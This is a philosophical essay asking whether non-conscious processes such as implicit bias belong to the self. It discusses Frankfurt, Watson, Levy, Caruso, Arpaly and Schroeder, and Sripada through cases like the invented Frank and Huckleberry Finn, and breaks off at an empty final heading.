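# Are Non-Conscious Mental Processes Part of the Self?

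## The question and the terms it needs

Much of what happens in a human mind happens without the person's knowledge. People see depth, put words in grammatical order, and like or dislike a stranger without being able to say how they do it. Psychologists call the processes responsible non-conscious or unconscious ("subconscious" is the popular word), and they have argued since the nineteenth century about how much of mental life works this way. Philosophers also ask whether these processes belong to the person or only happen to the person. The answer bears on how well people can know themselves and what others can fairly blame them for.

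*Implicit Bias* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an invented character named Frank who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home. Yet he distrusts feedback from female colleagues and hires men over equally qualified women. An implicit attitude may partly explain his behavior. This is an evaluation that psychologists infer from a person's fast or indirect responses rather than from what the person says.

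Is the bias Frank's? A colleague affected by it could reasonably think that his conduct shows his real opinion. Frank could answer that he grew up among stereotypes he never chose, and that they now come to mind like a tune stuck in his head. Some early research supported Frank's answer, suggesting that implicit biases reflect awareness of stereotypes rather than personal attitudes. This makes them look like processes that "happen to" people. Philosophers have since questioned what follows from those findings.

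### Three questions in one

Part of the difficulty is that "part of the self" runs together three questions.

One question is whether the process is mental at all. Frank's liver can affect his mood, and through it his judgement, but nobody counts the liver as part of his mind. Krickel (2022), in *The Unconscious Mind Worry*, asks "What renders unconscious phenomena mental?" This needs an answer because consciousness is the most obvious mark of the mental, and these processes lack it.

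Another question is whether the process is attributable to Frank. An act or attitude is attributable to someone when it reflects on them as theirs, whether or not they deserve blame for it. A sneer is normally attributable, unlike a facial tic. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that nobody should be blamed for a bias they are completely unaware of and have only because they live in a sexist culture. One could agree with her and still think that the bias reflects on the person who has it.

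Another question is whether Frank endorses the bias, or would include it in a description of himself. Reflective endorsement is approval of one's own desire or attitude after thinking about it. Endorsement and self-description usually go together, but a man may list his bad temper among his traits and wish he were rid of it.

In Frank's case, these questions have different answers. His bias seems to be mental because, unlike the processes in his liver, it is about something, namely women and their competence. He does not endorse it, and he would probably be dismayed if someone showed him his hiring record. It is harder to say whether the bias is attributable to him. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who takes a belief to be a whole pattern of dispositions to speak, feel and act, would call Frank an "in-between believer" in equality, because he fits only part of that pattern. The answers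 are different again for grammar. English speakers say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house", though most could not state the rule. Their grasp of it is mental and plausibly theirs, but nobody would include it in a self-description, and the question of whether they approve of it hardly arises.

People who disagree about someone like Frank are often answering different questions. "That isn't who I am" and "You did it, and you keep doing it" can both be true, because the first is about endorsement and the second is about attribution.

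### Consciousness and introspection

The word "conscious" is also ambiguous. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separated two concepts that philosophers and psychologists had been treating as one, access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, report and the guidance of action. Block gives report the least weight because he wants to leave room for access-conscious states in chimpanzees, but he grants that it is often the best practical guide to whether a state is access-conscious. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block thinks no one can define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, and that the most anyone can do is point to examples such as pains, tastes and the look of things.

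His main illustration is blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some patients blind in part of their visual field. When an experimenter flashes a line there and asks what they saw, they answer "nothing". Yet some of them can reliably guess, when asked, whether the line was vertical or horizontal. If we take these patients at their word, the line is conscious in neither sense. They do not experience it, and they can use the information only to make a prompted guess, not to reason or plan.

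Block distinguishes the two concepts with two examples. The first is an imagined "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt himself. The knowledge that there is a line comes into his thoughts without any visual experience, so he has access without experience. The second is someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block thinks the person was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The examples show that "he wasn't conscious of it" can mean either that he didn't experience something or that he had no access to it. They don't prove that either ever occurs without the other, because superblindsight is a thought experiment and other philosophers reject the idea of experience without access.

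When Frank reads a report by a female colleague and feels doubtful about it, the doubt is conscious in both of Block's senses, because he feels it and can cite it as a reason for seeking a second opinion. But he lacks access to the part her gender played in the doubt, so he cannot cite that. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues distinguish between awareness of a bias's content, its source and its impact, and argue that people typically have only the first. Frank may know that he feels some unease about women in senior posts without knowing where he got it or that it has been influencing his decisions.

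Frank might try to find out by introspection, which is learning about one's own current or very recent mental states in a way not open to an observer. This is roughly the common core of the definitions discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010). Philosophers disagree over whether introspection must also be direct, take effort, or detect something that was already there. If Frank notices the pattern by going through ten years of his hiring decisions, he learns something about himself but does not introspect, because anyone with the files could learn the same thing in the same way. If he introspects and finds no bias, he may still have one. According to the same entry, no major contemporary philosopher thinks that introspection can reach everything mental. Standard examples of what it misses are the early stages of vision and the detection of speech sounds.

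### Persons and their parts

Those examples suggest a way of dividing the mind that does not depend on whether a process is conscious. We say that a woman recognises a painting, and neuroscientists also say that the fusiform gyrus, a region of her brain, recognises faces. In 1969 the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the terms "personal level" for what a person does or thinks and "subpersonal level" for what parts of their brain do. Vision includes clear cases of subpersonal processing. *Unconscious Inference* (Cavanagh, 2025) describes how the visual system rapidly arrives at one coherent scene of objects, depth and light from the input to the eyes. The person sees the scene but takes no part in producing it.

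Some philosophers think it is a mistake to say that parts of the brain recognise or decide, since only a whole living creature can do such things. Dennett replied that parts of the brain turn out, surprisingly, to do things so much like guessing and deciding that we may stretch the ordinary words to cover them. Even if that is settled, we still have to say which states count as conscious and which as non-conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out the main options.

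Conscious awareness seems too strict a test of whether a state belongs to the person. Most people believe that oranges are not green, and believed it before they ever thought about it. The more promising test is integration, on which a state belongs to the person when it is suitably connected with the rest of their behaviour. The belief about oranges is connected in this way, since someone who holds it will leave the oranges alone when told to pick out the green fruit. How much integration is enough remains open, and Frank's case depends on the answer. His bias is personal-level, and so his own, if such a state need only guide his behaviour, but it is subpersonal if he must also be able to introspect and endorse it.

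The philosopher Tyler Burge proposes a more demanding version of the integration test, on which a perceptual representation typically belongs to the individual when it is available to "central, coordinating agency". Ian Phillips applies this test in Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception*. In one experiment, people identified the colour of a patch about 25 milliseconds faster when an earlier patch, which they could not detect, had matched it in surface colour. Phillips argues that activity inside the visual system is enough to explain this effect, so it gives no reason to say that the person perceived the earlier colour. By that standard, Frank's bias is a much better candidate than the undetected patch, since hiring is a central exercise of agency. But a bias could influence a decision without ever being available to the person deciding, and in that case the test gives no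 clear answer.

Not everyone equates the self with the personal level. *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* argues for "decoupling" the two. The levels are also primarily kinds of explanation, so a personal and a subpersonal account may describe the same state. Frank's distrust could still be his own even if we found the brain mechanism behind it.

### What psychologists mean by "unconscious"

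Psychologists work with two definitions, and a finding under one may be irrelevant under the other.

On the narrower definition, an unconscious process is one set off by a subliminal stimulus, meaning one the person did not consciously perceive. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), in which 32 researchers try to agree on methods, adopts a version of this definition. Participants must be unable to report the critical content of the stimulus, which must still have a measurable effect. The paper explicitly sets aside what it calls implicit processing, where people perceive the stimulus but not its effect on them. Frank falls outside the paper's definition because he can see that his colleague is a woman.

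Social psychologists have traditionally used a broader definition of "unconscious". In *The Unconscious Mind* (2008), John Bargh and Ezequiel Morsella complain that cognitive psychology equates the unconscious with the subliminal, whereas social psychology has defined it by lack of intention. A process is unconscious in this broader sense if the person did not intend it or did not notice its influence, even if the stimulus was in plain view. Frank's bias clearly meets this definition.

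There is a fair case for the broader definition. Subliminal flashes are rare outside laboratories, and a commentary on *Definitely maybe* (2017) compares studying the unconscious only through them to studying human memory only through the memorising of lists. But unawareness of an influence is much harder to establish than unawareness of a stimulus. Stafford (2014), in *The perspectival shift*, points out that people may deny an influence because they feel social pressure to do so, or because they share common beliefs about what affects behaviour. They may also leave it out because it was minor. Suppose Frank says that his colleague's sex had nothing to do with his doubts. He may be ignorant of its effect, or embarrassed by it, or roughly right, if her sex mattered much less to him than the thin evidence in her report. Stafford adds that experiments usually compare group averages, and that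 a factor which reliably moves an average can be marginal in each person's choice.

One definition can cover both usages if it accounts for Stafford's worry. A non-conscious process is one that affects thought or behaviour but that the person cannot report, even when someone promptly asks the right question and the person has no motive to hide the answer. Failing to mention a process is therefore not enough to make it non-conscious.

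### From Freud to the cognitive unconscious

Many readers still associate the word "unconscious" with Sigmund Freud, who used it in two senses. In the descriptive sense, it covers any mental state outside awareness at a given moment, including memories that a person could call up at once. Freud called these memories "preconscious", and the definition given above excludes them because people can report them when asked. In the dynamic sense, it covers only what repression keeps out of awareness. Repression is a defensive force that works against a thought's natural tendency to become conscious. Freud wrote in 1915 that "the repressed is a part of the unconscious", not the whole of it.

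Wakefield (2018), in *“Unconscious” as “Mental and Not Conscious”*, argues that commentators have missed how separate Freud kept the claim that a thought is unconscious from the claim that it is repressed. Repression is an extra hypothesis about why a thought is unconscious, and it could be wrong even if the thought is unconscious. As early as 1900, Freud held that ordinary waking life was enough to prove that unconscious mental processes exist, without evidence from dreams or hysteria. One of his favourite examples was a presiding officer who, expecting a stormy sitting of the legislature, declared it closed when he meant to declare it open. The officer had a motive he was not attending to, but he might have cheerfully recognised it if asked.

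Wakefield also notes that even if repression occurs, the repressed thought may not survive as a thought. It might be destroyed, or leave behind only a physical disposition to think it again. John Stuart Mill gave the second, physiological explanation for thoughts that people lose through habitual inattention.

Experimental psychology developed its own idea of the unconscious. Kihlstrom (2009), in *Unconscious Cognition*, traces it from Leibniz's tiny unnoticed perceptions and from Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued in the nineteenth century that conscious seeing rests on unconscious inferences. Behaviourism, which confined psychology to observable behaviour, then kept the subject out of serious discussion for decades. It returned with the study of information processing. In the mid-1970s psychologists began to distinguish controlled processes, which are deliberate and take up attention, from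 automatic ones, which a stimulus sets off whether the person wants it or not. For example, people stumble when naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, because they cannot help reading the word. Other evidence came from patients with amnesia, who could not remember words they had just studied but were influenced by them to a normal degree when completing word fragments. Arthur Reber's volunteers learned to tell, at better than chance, which strings of letters obeyed an artificial grammar, but they could not describe the grammar.

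Psychologists call these processes the cognitive unconscious. The studies support something like Freud's descriptive claim, but they neither support nor undermine his dynamic claim about repression. The amnesic patient has no motive for forgetting a list of words, and people have no need to defend themselves against a rule about letter strings.

The two traditions also differ over who or what unconscious processes belong to. Freud attributed unconscious wishes to the person who had them. In 1933 he wrote that we relate to an unconscious process as we do to a process in someone else's mind, "except that it is in fact one of our own". Cognitive scientists more often attribute the unconscious processes they study to subsystems of the brain. Frank's bias is hard to place in either tradition because it looks like an attitude, which is something a person has, but the methods that detect it come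 from the study of automatic processing.

There are three competing views of Frank's case. According to the first, the self consists only of states that are conscious or that the person endorses, so Frank's bias is something that happens to him. According to the second, the self also includes non-conscious beliefs, desires and cares, and the bias is Frank's to the degree that it is deep-seated and fits with his other beliefs and desires. According to the third, there is not much of an unconscious mind to include, so there is no hidden attitude behind Frank's behaviour for him to own or disown.

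## The view that only conscious or endorsed states are the self

A man trying to stop smoking may crave a cigarette, hate the craving, and say that it is stronger than he is. Philosophers who limit the self to conscious or endorsed states think there is something right in speaking of the craving as separate from him. In their view, a desire can occur in a person's head without being his own, just as his arm can twitch without his moving it.

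### Frankfurt's addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt focuses on one kind of second-order desire, the second-order volition, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand them, yet not want it ever to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire to feel the craving but no second-order volition in its favour. A person who has such a volition identifies with the desire he wants to act on, and it is his own in a way that his other desires are not.

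Frankfurt compares three addicts whose cravings have the same physical cause and are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always gives in. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt grants that both desires are literally his. But by siding with the desire to abstain, the addict makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from the desire for the drug, so he can meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The "wanton" addict may have the same two desires, but he does not care which of them wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

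None of the three addicts can resist the craving, but only the unwilling addict can reasonably call it a force other than his own. So whether a desire is alien to someone must depend on more than where it occurs or how strong it is, and the obvious candidate is his attitude to it.

Frankfurt's account does not require the desires to be conscious, and he says explicitly that people can want things without knowing it. This makes the account hard to apply to Frank, who believes in equality but distrusts his female colleagues' work, because he cannot endorse or reject a bias he has never noticed.

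*Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005) describes identification in less demanding terms, as acceptance. People normally accept what they find in their minds, sometimes gladly and sometimes in "weary resignation", and hardly notice that they do. The exceptions are like tics, such as an obsessive thought that the sun is about to explode, which the person does not really believe. Frankfurt imagines a loving father who suddenly has a desire to kill his son and is revolted by it. In Frankfurt's view, despite this desire, the father does not really want to kill his son and does not have even a weak reason to do so.

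Unlike the father's impulse, Frank's bias never bursts in on him, and he has never recoiled from it. The account could be read to mean that people accept by default whatever they do not reject, in which case the bias may be Frank's. It could also be read to mean that acceptance takes some actual willingness, which he has not given.

### Wanting and valuing

Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, offers a version that handles Frank better. Watson distinguishes what people want from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no good at all in doing so. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that he would set out, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values make up his standpoint on the world.

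Watson also notes that upbringing can leave people with attitudes that resemble values. Someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may still feel averse to it, and guilty about it, long after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. The aversion comes from his upbringing alone, so Watson does not count it among his values. If Frank's distrust of women is left over from his upbringing in the same way, then whether or not he has noticed it, it falls outside his values too, because he would not defend it in a cool moment.

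### Levy's argument from consciousness

Neil Levy, another philosopher, argues that consciousness itself makes the difference. He defends what he calls the consciousness thesis, that people are morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy’s Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, sets out the argument of Levy's 2014 book. By "conscious" Levy means something close to Block's access consciousness. The person must be able to retrieve the information easily, without a leading question, and use it in reasoning. The part of the argument that concerns the self has five steps:

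1. Consciousness makes information available throughout the mind. Levy relies here on global workspace theory, according to which the brain broadcasts conscious information to many systems that otherwise work separately, while non-conscious information reaches fewer of them.
2. Only information that is available in this way can be checked against the full range of a person's beliefs, values and commitments.
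3. An act expresses the person's own view of what matters only if those attitudes had the chance to bear on it, and so to stop it if it conflicted with them.
4. An act gets its moral significance from particular facts about it, for example that it hurts an innocent person or that it favours a man because he is a man.
5. So an act with that significance expresses the person only if he was conscious of those facts.

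Levy's most dramatic example is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, apparently while sleepwalking. He strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. A court acquitted him. Levy explains such behaviour by "action scripts", chains of well-practised movements that, once triggered, run to completion. They can guide a car through the streets, but they respond only to cues the person has learned to respond to. If Parks was asleep, he was not conscious that his mother-in-law was begging him to stop, and nothing he cared about could make him stop.

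Frank is awake, so a better comparison is an experiment by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, which Levy also discusses. Participants assessed a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was the reverse. Participants rated the man as better qualified whichever profile he had, and they gave more weight to whichever strength was his. Levy concludes that they were conscious only of a confabulated criterion, which they sincerely gave as their reason although it did not explain their choice. They could check "a police chief needs to be streetwise" against their values and find it acceptable, but they could not check their preference for a man, because they were not conscious of it.

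Stafford's caution about group averages applies here. Different people saw the two versions, so the results do not show which participants would have changed their criterion if the sexes had been switched.

We can stipulate the facts in Frank's case, though. He reads his colleague's report and thinks that its evidence is weak. That thought is conscious, so he can compare it with his standards for evidence, and it seems reasonable. He is not conscious that her being a woman helped produce the thought, so he never compares that influence with his belief in equality. If he had, he would have reconsidered. Levy would therefore say that Frank's distrust is sexist but does not express his view of women.

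The third step is the weakest. Suppose a man's hidden contempt for women agrees with much else that he thinks and does. He has never checked it against his other attitudes, but it would have passed the check, and it is not obvious why the missing check should make the contempt any less his. The second step is partly empirical, since it depends on how far implicit attitudes are cut off from the rest of a person's mind. The first step depends on global workspace theory, and *Restoring Control* (Levy, 2007) presents an earlier version of the argument as holding only if that theory is correct.

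### What makes the endorsement one's own?

Philosophers still discuss Watson's objection to Frankfurt that a second-order volition is only another desire. If the unwilling addict can be estranged from his craving, it seems he could also be estranged from his wish to be free of it, for example, if the wish comes from a puritanical upbringing he has grown to resent. We could say the wish is his if he has a third-order desire in its favour, but then the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end. As Watson puts it, adding higher-order desires to the conflict merely increases "the number of contenders".

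Frankfurt anticipated the regress and argued that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, because he thereby decides that no question about higher-order desires remains. Watson thought this arbitrary because, if the commitment is just a refusal to go on asking, it does not explain why this desire represents the person and the others do not.

Frankfurt later appealed to decisions. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare mention his comparison with someone who checks a sum repeatedly and eventually settles on an answer. Stopping there need not be arbitrary if he has no doubts left. Later still, Frankfurt analysed identification as a kind of satisfaction with one's desires. James Stacey Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that this fails too, because it still makes identification depend on a person's attitudes towards his own desires.

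Watson's own account does not need higher-order desires. He says that people usually ask what is worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on, and that they cannot step back from all their values at once, because they can reject some only from the standpoint of others. This stops the regress but leaves open where the values came from. Frank may have picked up his belief in equality from his surroundings, just as he picked up his bias.

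The philosopher Susan Wolf illustrated this worry with a character called JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo absorbs his father's values as a child, grows up to imprison and torture people on a whim, and fully approves of being that sort of person. Wolf thinks it doubtful that he is responsible for what he does. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) gave versions of the story to students, who rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. The average was 5.8 when the story left out his childhood and 4.77 when he had grown up under his father in a country cut off from the world. The students blamed him less because of his upbringing, but still rated him above the midpoint, which was labelled "somewhat blameworthy". They apparently did not think that people must have chosen their values to be responsible for acting on them. Frankfurt likewise says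 in his 2005 lectures that people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, whether or not they produced them.

So defenders of the view can stop the regress only by treating some attitudes as a person's own without further endorsement. They then need a reason to grant this status to the attitudes a person can state but not to those he cannot.

### Whims and lapses

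People do many things they never endorse at any level. A woman walking home turns down a side street because she feels like it. She has no view about whether this desire should move her, and the detour has nothing to do with her idea of a good life, but it would still be strange to say that the detour happened to her. Faraci and Shoemaker list whims among the standard objections to views of this kind, along with negligence and cases like that of Huckleberry Finn, who does the right thing against his own principles.

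Frankfurt can say that she accepts the desire without thinking about it. He already held in 1971 that people can, without forethought or effort, act on the desires they want to be moved by. This is a plausible account of the walk. But it reduces endorsement to little more than a lack of objection, and Frank has never objected to his bias either.

Negligence is a harder case for this view. The philosopher George Sher describes a mother, Allessandra, who gets so caught up in her children's account of some misbehaviour that she forgets about the dog waiting in her hot car. Another of his characters, Ryland, is too self-absorbed to see that her anecdote is hurting some of her listeners. Neither woman endorses what she does or is conscious of what is wrong with it, but most of us would blame them both. Sher thinks we would be right to, because their failures result from the beliefs, desires and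 attitudes, conscious or not, that make them who they are.

Levy replies that explaining why Ryland failed to notice the hurt does not show that she had any control over that failure. She may still be indirectly responsible if her self-absorption results from conscious choices she made earlier. If it does not, Levy thinks we should accept that she is not to blame, however odd that sounds.

He may well be right about control. But Ryland's self-absorption looks like a fact about what she is like, and her friends would probably mention it if asked to describe her. Being unable to control it would not make it any less a fact about her.

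### Endorsement and self-flattery

If the self consists of what a person endorses, then he can apparently keep his faults out of it by disapproving of them. His generous acts would express who he is, but his mean ones would not. Frank, who is proud of being a fair employer, would obviously benefit from this view.

Frankfurt holds that people who want to disclaim responsibility for a trait must renounce it and also struggle conscientiously to keep it from affecting what they do. The unwilling addict meets this condition but Frank does not, although he has the excuse of not knowing that there is anything to struggle against. Watson requires the moment of reflection to be free of self-deception. He also says that people's values must have a considerable hold on their motives, so if a supposed value never inclines someone to act, we should conclude that they do not hold it. If Frank's belief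 in equality made no difference to how he treated anyone, Watson would not count it as one of Frank's values.

These conditions rule out empty professions, but they do not help people who are sincere and mistaken about what moves them. In *The importance of self-knowledge for free action*, Gurrola (2022) argues that implicit bias produces this mistake. A person deliberates, settles on a reason he endorses, and believes he acted on it, when the better explanation is a bias he would disown. Gurrola still holds that free action is action from endorsed desires, and he concludes that such a person is less free than he feels. He proposes that people learn how their unreflective attitudes influence their decisions so that they can address them.

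A defender can accept all of this. Frankfurt and Watson give accounts of what makes a desire someone's own, and such an account can be correct even if people often misapply it to themselves. But a defender who accepts this must treat Frank's sincere denial as poor evidence about whether his decisions come from his values.

### Caruso's wider scepticism

Gregg Caruso thinks that Levy's argument excuses far more people than Levy allows. In a 2012 book, Caruso had argued that so much of what people do depends on processes outside their awareness that they lack the control that responsibility requires. Levy replied in the 2014 book by distinguishing between not knowing what one is doing and not knowing everything that influenced one to do it. He uses the example of a study in which students at a Princeton seminary, on their way to give a talk, came across a man slumped in a doorway, coughing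 and moaning. Of those told to hurry, 10 per cent stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those with time to spare. Levy holds the students who walked past responsible. They may not have realised how much the hurry affected them, but they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help, so they could compare that with their values.

Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, grants the consciousness thesis but challenges this use of it. In one of his examples, people made sentences out of scrambled words and then had to report to an experimenter who was busy talking. Of those given words about rudeness, 67 per cent interrupted, compared with 38 per cent of a control group and 16 per cent of those given words about politeness. None suspected that the words had affected them. Caruso thinks a person in this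 position is probably not conscious of being rude and has some confabulated reason in mind, like the people who assessed the police chiefs. In another example, Israeli judges granted parole in about 65 per cent of cases at the start of a session and in almost none by the end, and the rate returned to 65 per cent after a food break. Caruso attributes the decline to mental fatigue that the judges did not notice.

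These studies date from 1996 and 2011, and psychologists now doubt much of the research on priming and mental fatigue from that period. But Caruso's point does not depend on these results, because it concerns what Levy should say if such influences exist.

Levy's distinction fits the rude interrupters better than it fits the judges. The interrupters knew that they were breaking into a conversation, which is most of what made the act rude. A judge knows that he is refusing parole, but the refusal would be unfair because tiredness caused it. Frank likewise knows that he is turning down a woman, but his decision is unfair because he is turning her down for being a woman. In both cases the decision's moral significance lies largely in its cause, which the person deciding does not know. If Levy excuses Frank, it is hard to see how he can avoid excusing the judge.

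This would not excuse everyone. Caruso says it is an open empirical question how many of our choices such influences affect. Levy would not be very troubled if people were responsible for fewer acts, since he wrote in 2007 that responsibility is probably "a relatively scarce good". Both also believe, for philosophical reasons unrelated to consciousness, that nobody ever truly deserves blame.

### Blame and ownership

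Much of Levy's case is about when blame is fair, which has few consequences for the self. Levy asks us to imagine two psychologically identical women, Eileen and Eleanor. Both campaign against racism, have a slight implicit preference for white faces, and work hard to keep it from affecting what they do. Then Eileen, through no fault of her own, is too tired or distracted to hold the bias in check, and she treats someone unfairly. Levy argues that she is not to blame, since only bad luck separates her from Eleanor. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the bias is part of either woman. They have the same bias, so if it is part of one of them, it is part of the other.

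Levy himself says that we may criticise people for racist attitudes that we cannot fairly blame them for. As Faraci and Shoemaker describe, Watson later made a similar distinction between judging that an act reveals a fault in someone and holding that person to account for it.

Psychoanalysis is another example of the difference. The philosopher Peter Strawson observed that we tend to suspend resentment towards people whose behaviour makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes, and that an analyst does this with a patient. The analyst still assumes that those purposes are the patient's, and the treatment is meant to help the patient act on conscious ones instead.

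Levy's claim that unchecked attitudes do not express the person is the part of his argument that concerns the self. If it is correct, Frank's hiring decisions do not show what he thinks of women when he considers the matter. His colleagues could accept this, stop blaming him, and still regard the bias as one of his traits, like a bad temper he regrets. To persuade them otherwise, Levy would have to show that a person's self is limited to his considered views, but he assumes this in his argument from consciousness.

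## The view that the self includes non-conscious beliefs, desires and cares

Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, reject the assumption that Levy's argument depends on. They propose a "whole self", whereas earlier philosophers had identified the "real self" with one part of the mind, such as reason or second-order volitions. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that people deserve praise or blame for an act to the degree that the beliefs and desires behind it fit into their personality as a whole. These beliefs and desires need not be conscious, and the person need not approve of them.

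### Huckleberry Finn

Their main example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When Jim talks about soon being free, Huck's conscience torments him for helping to rob Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men looking for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) quotes Huck's account of what happened next: "I warn't man enough – hadn't the spunk of a rabbit". He tells them the man is white, and goes back to the raft feeling low because he is sure he has done wrong.

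Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement, as when someone on a diet eats cake. Huck's case is inverse akrasia, because he does the right thing against a mistaken judgement. Most readers think that his lie shows what he is really like. This is awkward for anyone who identifies the self with considered views, because Huck's considered view is that he should hand Jim over. The lie would then have to be something that overcame him, like the unwilling addict's craving.

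For that to be so, Huck must have lied for a good reason, not out of mere squeamishness. Jonathan Bennett thought that Huck's sympathy for Jim had defeated the bad morality he grew up with. Arpaly (2003), in *Unprincipled virtue*, credits him with more than sympathy. On the river, Huck has constantly taken in evidence that Jim is a person just like him, and he acts on that perception though he has never thought it over and can't state it. Arpaly holds more generally that people can respond to a moral reason without knowing that they are doing so, and that they deserve praise for how much they care about what matters morally.

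Clarke objects that this does not fit the end of the novel. Jim is captured again, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer spend three weeks staging an elaborate escape for Tom's amusement when they could easily have freed him at once. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and they fill his cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. Huck is pleased with how well the candlestick worked. Clarke concludes that Huck never came to see Jim as a person.

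The theory does not depend on the novel, since a boy like Huck in the canoe scene could exist even if Twain's Huck is worse than that scene suggests. But Arpaly calls Huck's racism shallow and his concern for Jim deep, and racism that lets a boy torment his friend for three weeks is not very shallow. A single lie told under pressure is weak evidence of which of his attitudes were deep.

### Depth and conflict

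Arpaly and Schroeder use two measures of how well a state fits into the whole self. The first is depth: roughly, a belief or desire is deep if much of what the person thinks, feels and does depends on it. A woman's love for her daughter is deep in this sense, unlike her preference for window seats. The second is how little the state conflicts with the person's other deep states, with conflicts with shallow states hardly counting.

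A desire's depth is not the same as its strength. A kleptomaniac's urge to steal may be overwhelming while it lasts, yet have little to do with the rest of her life. If she has also been mildly stingy all her life, and this affects how she tips, votes and treats her guests, then the stinginess is more her own than the urge is.

This approach avoids the regress that troubled Frankfurt, because a desire can be someone's own without a further desire in its favour. It also gives a clear answer about JoJo, the dictator's son. His cruelty is deep and nothing in him opposes it, so it is thoroughly his own, whether or not we should blame him for it.

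A drawback of this view is that it makes ownership of a mental state a matter of degree. Some states will score high on one measure and low on the other. A man may have resented his sister for thirty years and loved her for just as long, and it is not obvious how to weigh the depth of his resentment against its conflict with his love.

### Sripada's cares

Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, gives a more selective account, in which the deep self consists entirely of what the person cares about. In one of his examples, Katya wants to catch a bus so that she can get to class, pass organic chemistry, earn a medical degree and become a good doctor. These desires all derive from something she wants for its own sake, because she cares about relieving suffering.

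Sripada identifies a care by four effects:

- It motivates the person for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
- It makes the person want to go on caring. Someone who could take a pill to erase one of her cares would not shrug at the offer, and even if she had good reason to take it, she would feel some loss.
- It inclines her to judge that the thing she cares about is good or worth pursuing.
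- It ties her emotions to how that thing fares. A man who cares about children displaced by a war feels anxious when a hostile resolution is coming, glad when the children's lives improve, and sad when they get worse.

A person can care about something without knowing it, and she can be wrong about what she cares about. Watson thought that a cool, honest moment would reveal someone's values. Sripada replies that a man with a puritanical upbringing might calmly go on judging that sex is sinful even though he does not really care about sexual propriety. Perhaps he cares about pleasing his family and his church. He might learn what he really cares about only when he feels intense lust.

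Sripada also holds that an act expresses a care only if the care exerts an influence in favour of that act within the psychological process that produces it. It is not enough for the care to cause the act. Suppose Jimmy's son is missing in Afghanistan, and Jimmy worries until he gets a headache and takes an aspirin. His love for his son caused him to take the aspirin, but taking it does not express that love. A care can exert the required influence outside awareness. For example, a selfish film director feels jealous as he watches his son win a prize that he wanted himself. He did not decide to feel jealous, but his care for his own success led him to see the prize as something taken from him.

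Whims are less of a problem for this view than for endorsement theories. If the idea of going to an amusement park just pops into Jill's head, it probably appeals to her because of something she cares about, such as company or adventure, even if she cannot say what.

Sripada allows that the self can be inconsistent or bad. Someone can care about two incompatible things without being irrational, and an act needs support from only one care to express the self. He imagines a woman who loves her husband but flirts with a colleague because she is also vain and wants men's attention. Her vanity is part of her self, even though it is a small part and most of her other cares oppose it. This answers the worry that people can keep their faults out of the self by disapproving of them.

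Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, imagines that Huck instead masters his reluctance and hands Jim over, as he judges he should. Huck seems blameworthy, even though by hypothesis his judgement is unconnected with anything he cares about. So people can be to blame for acts that do not express their deep selves. A defender might answer that this Huck must care a little about property or about fitting in. Rudy-Hiller replies that one could find a care behind almost any act this way, even the unwilling addict's. He adds that a norm can motivate people who do not care about it, like someone who has kept a kosher diet since childhood and one day realises that the rules mean nothing to her.

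The objection succeeds against the claim that blame requires self-expression, but it leaves open what the self consists of. It also shows that, oddly, Sripada's account might exclude from Huck's self a conviction that he holds sincerely and makes great sacrifices to act on. Arpaly and Schroeder count beliefs as well as motives as part of the self, so they can more naturally say that the conviction is part of Huck, though perhaps a shallow part.

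### Acting without knowing why

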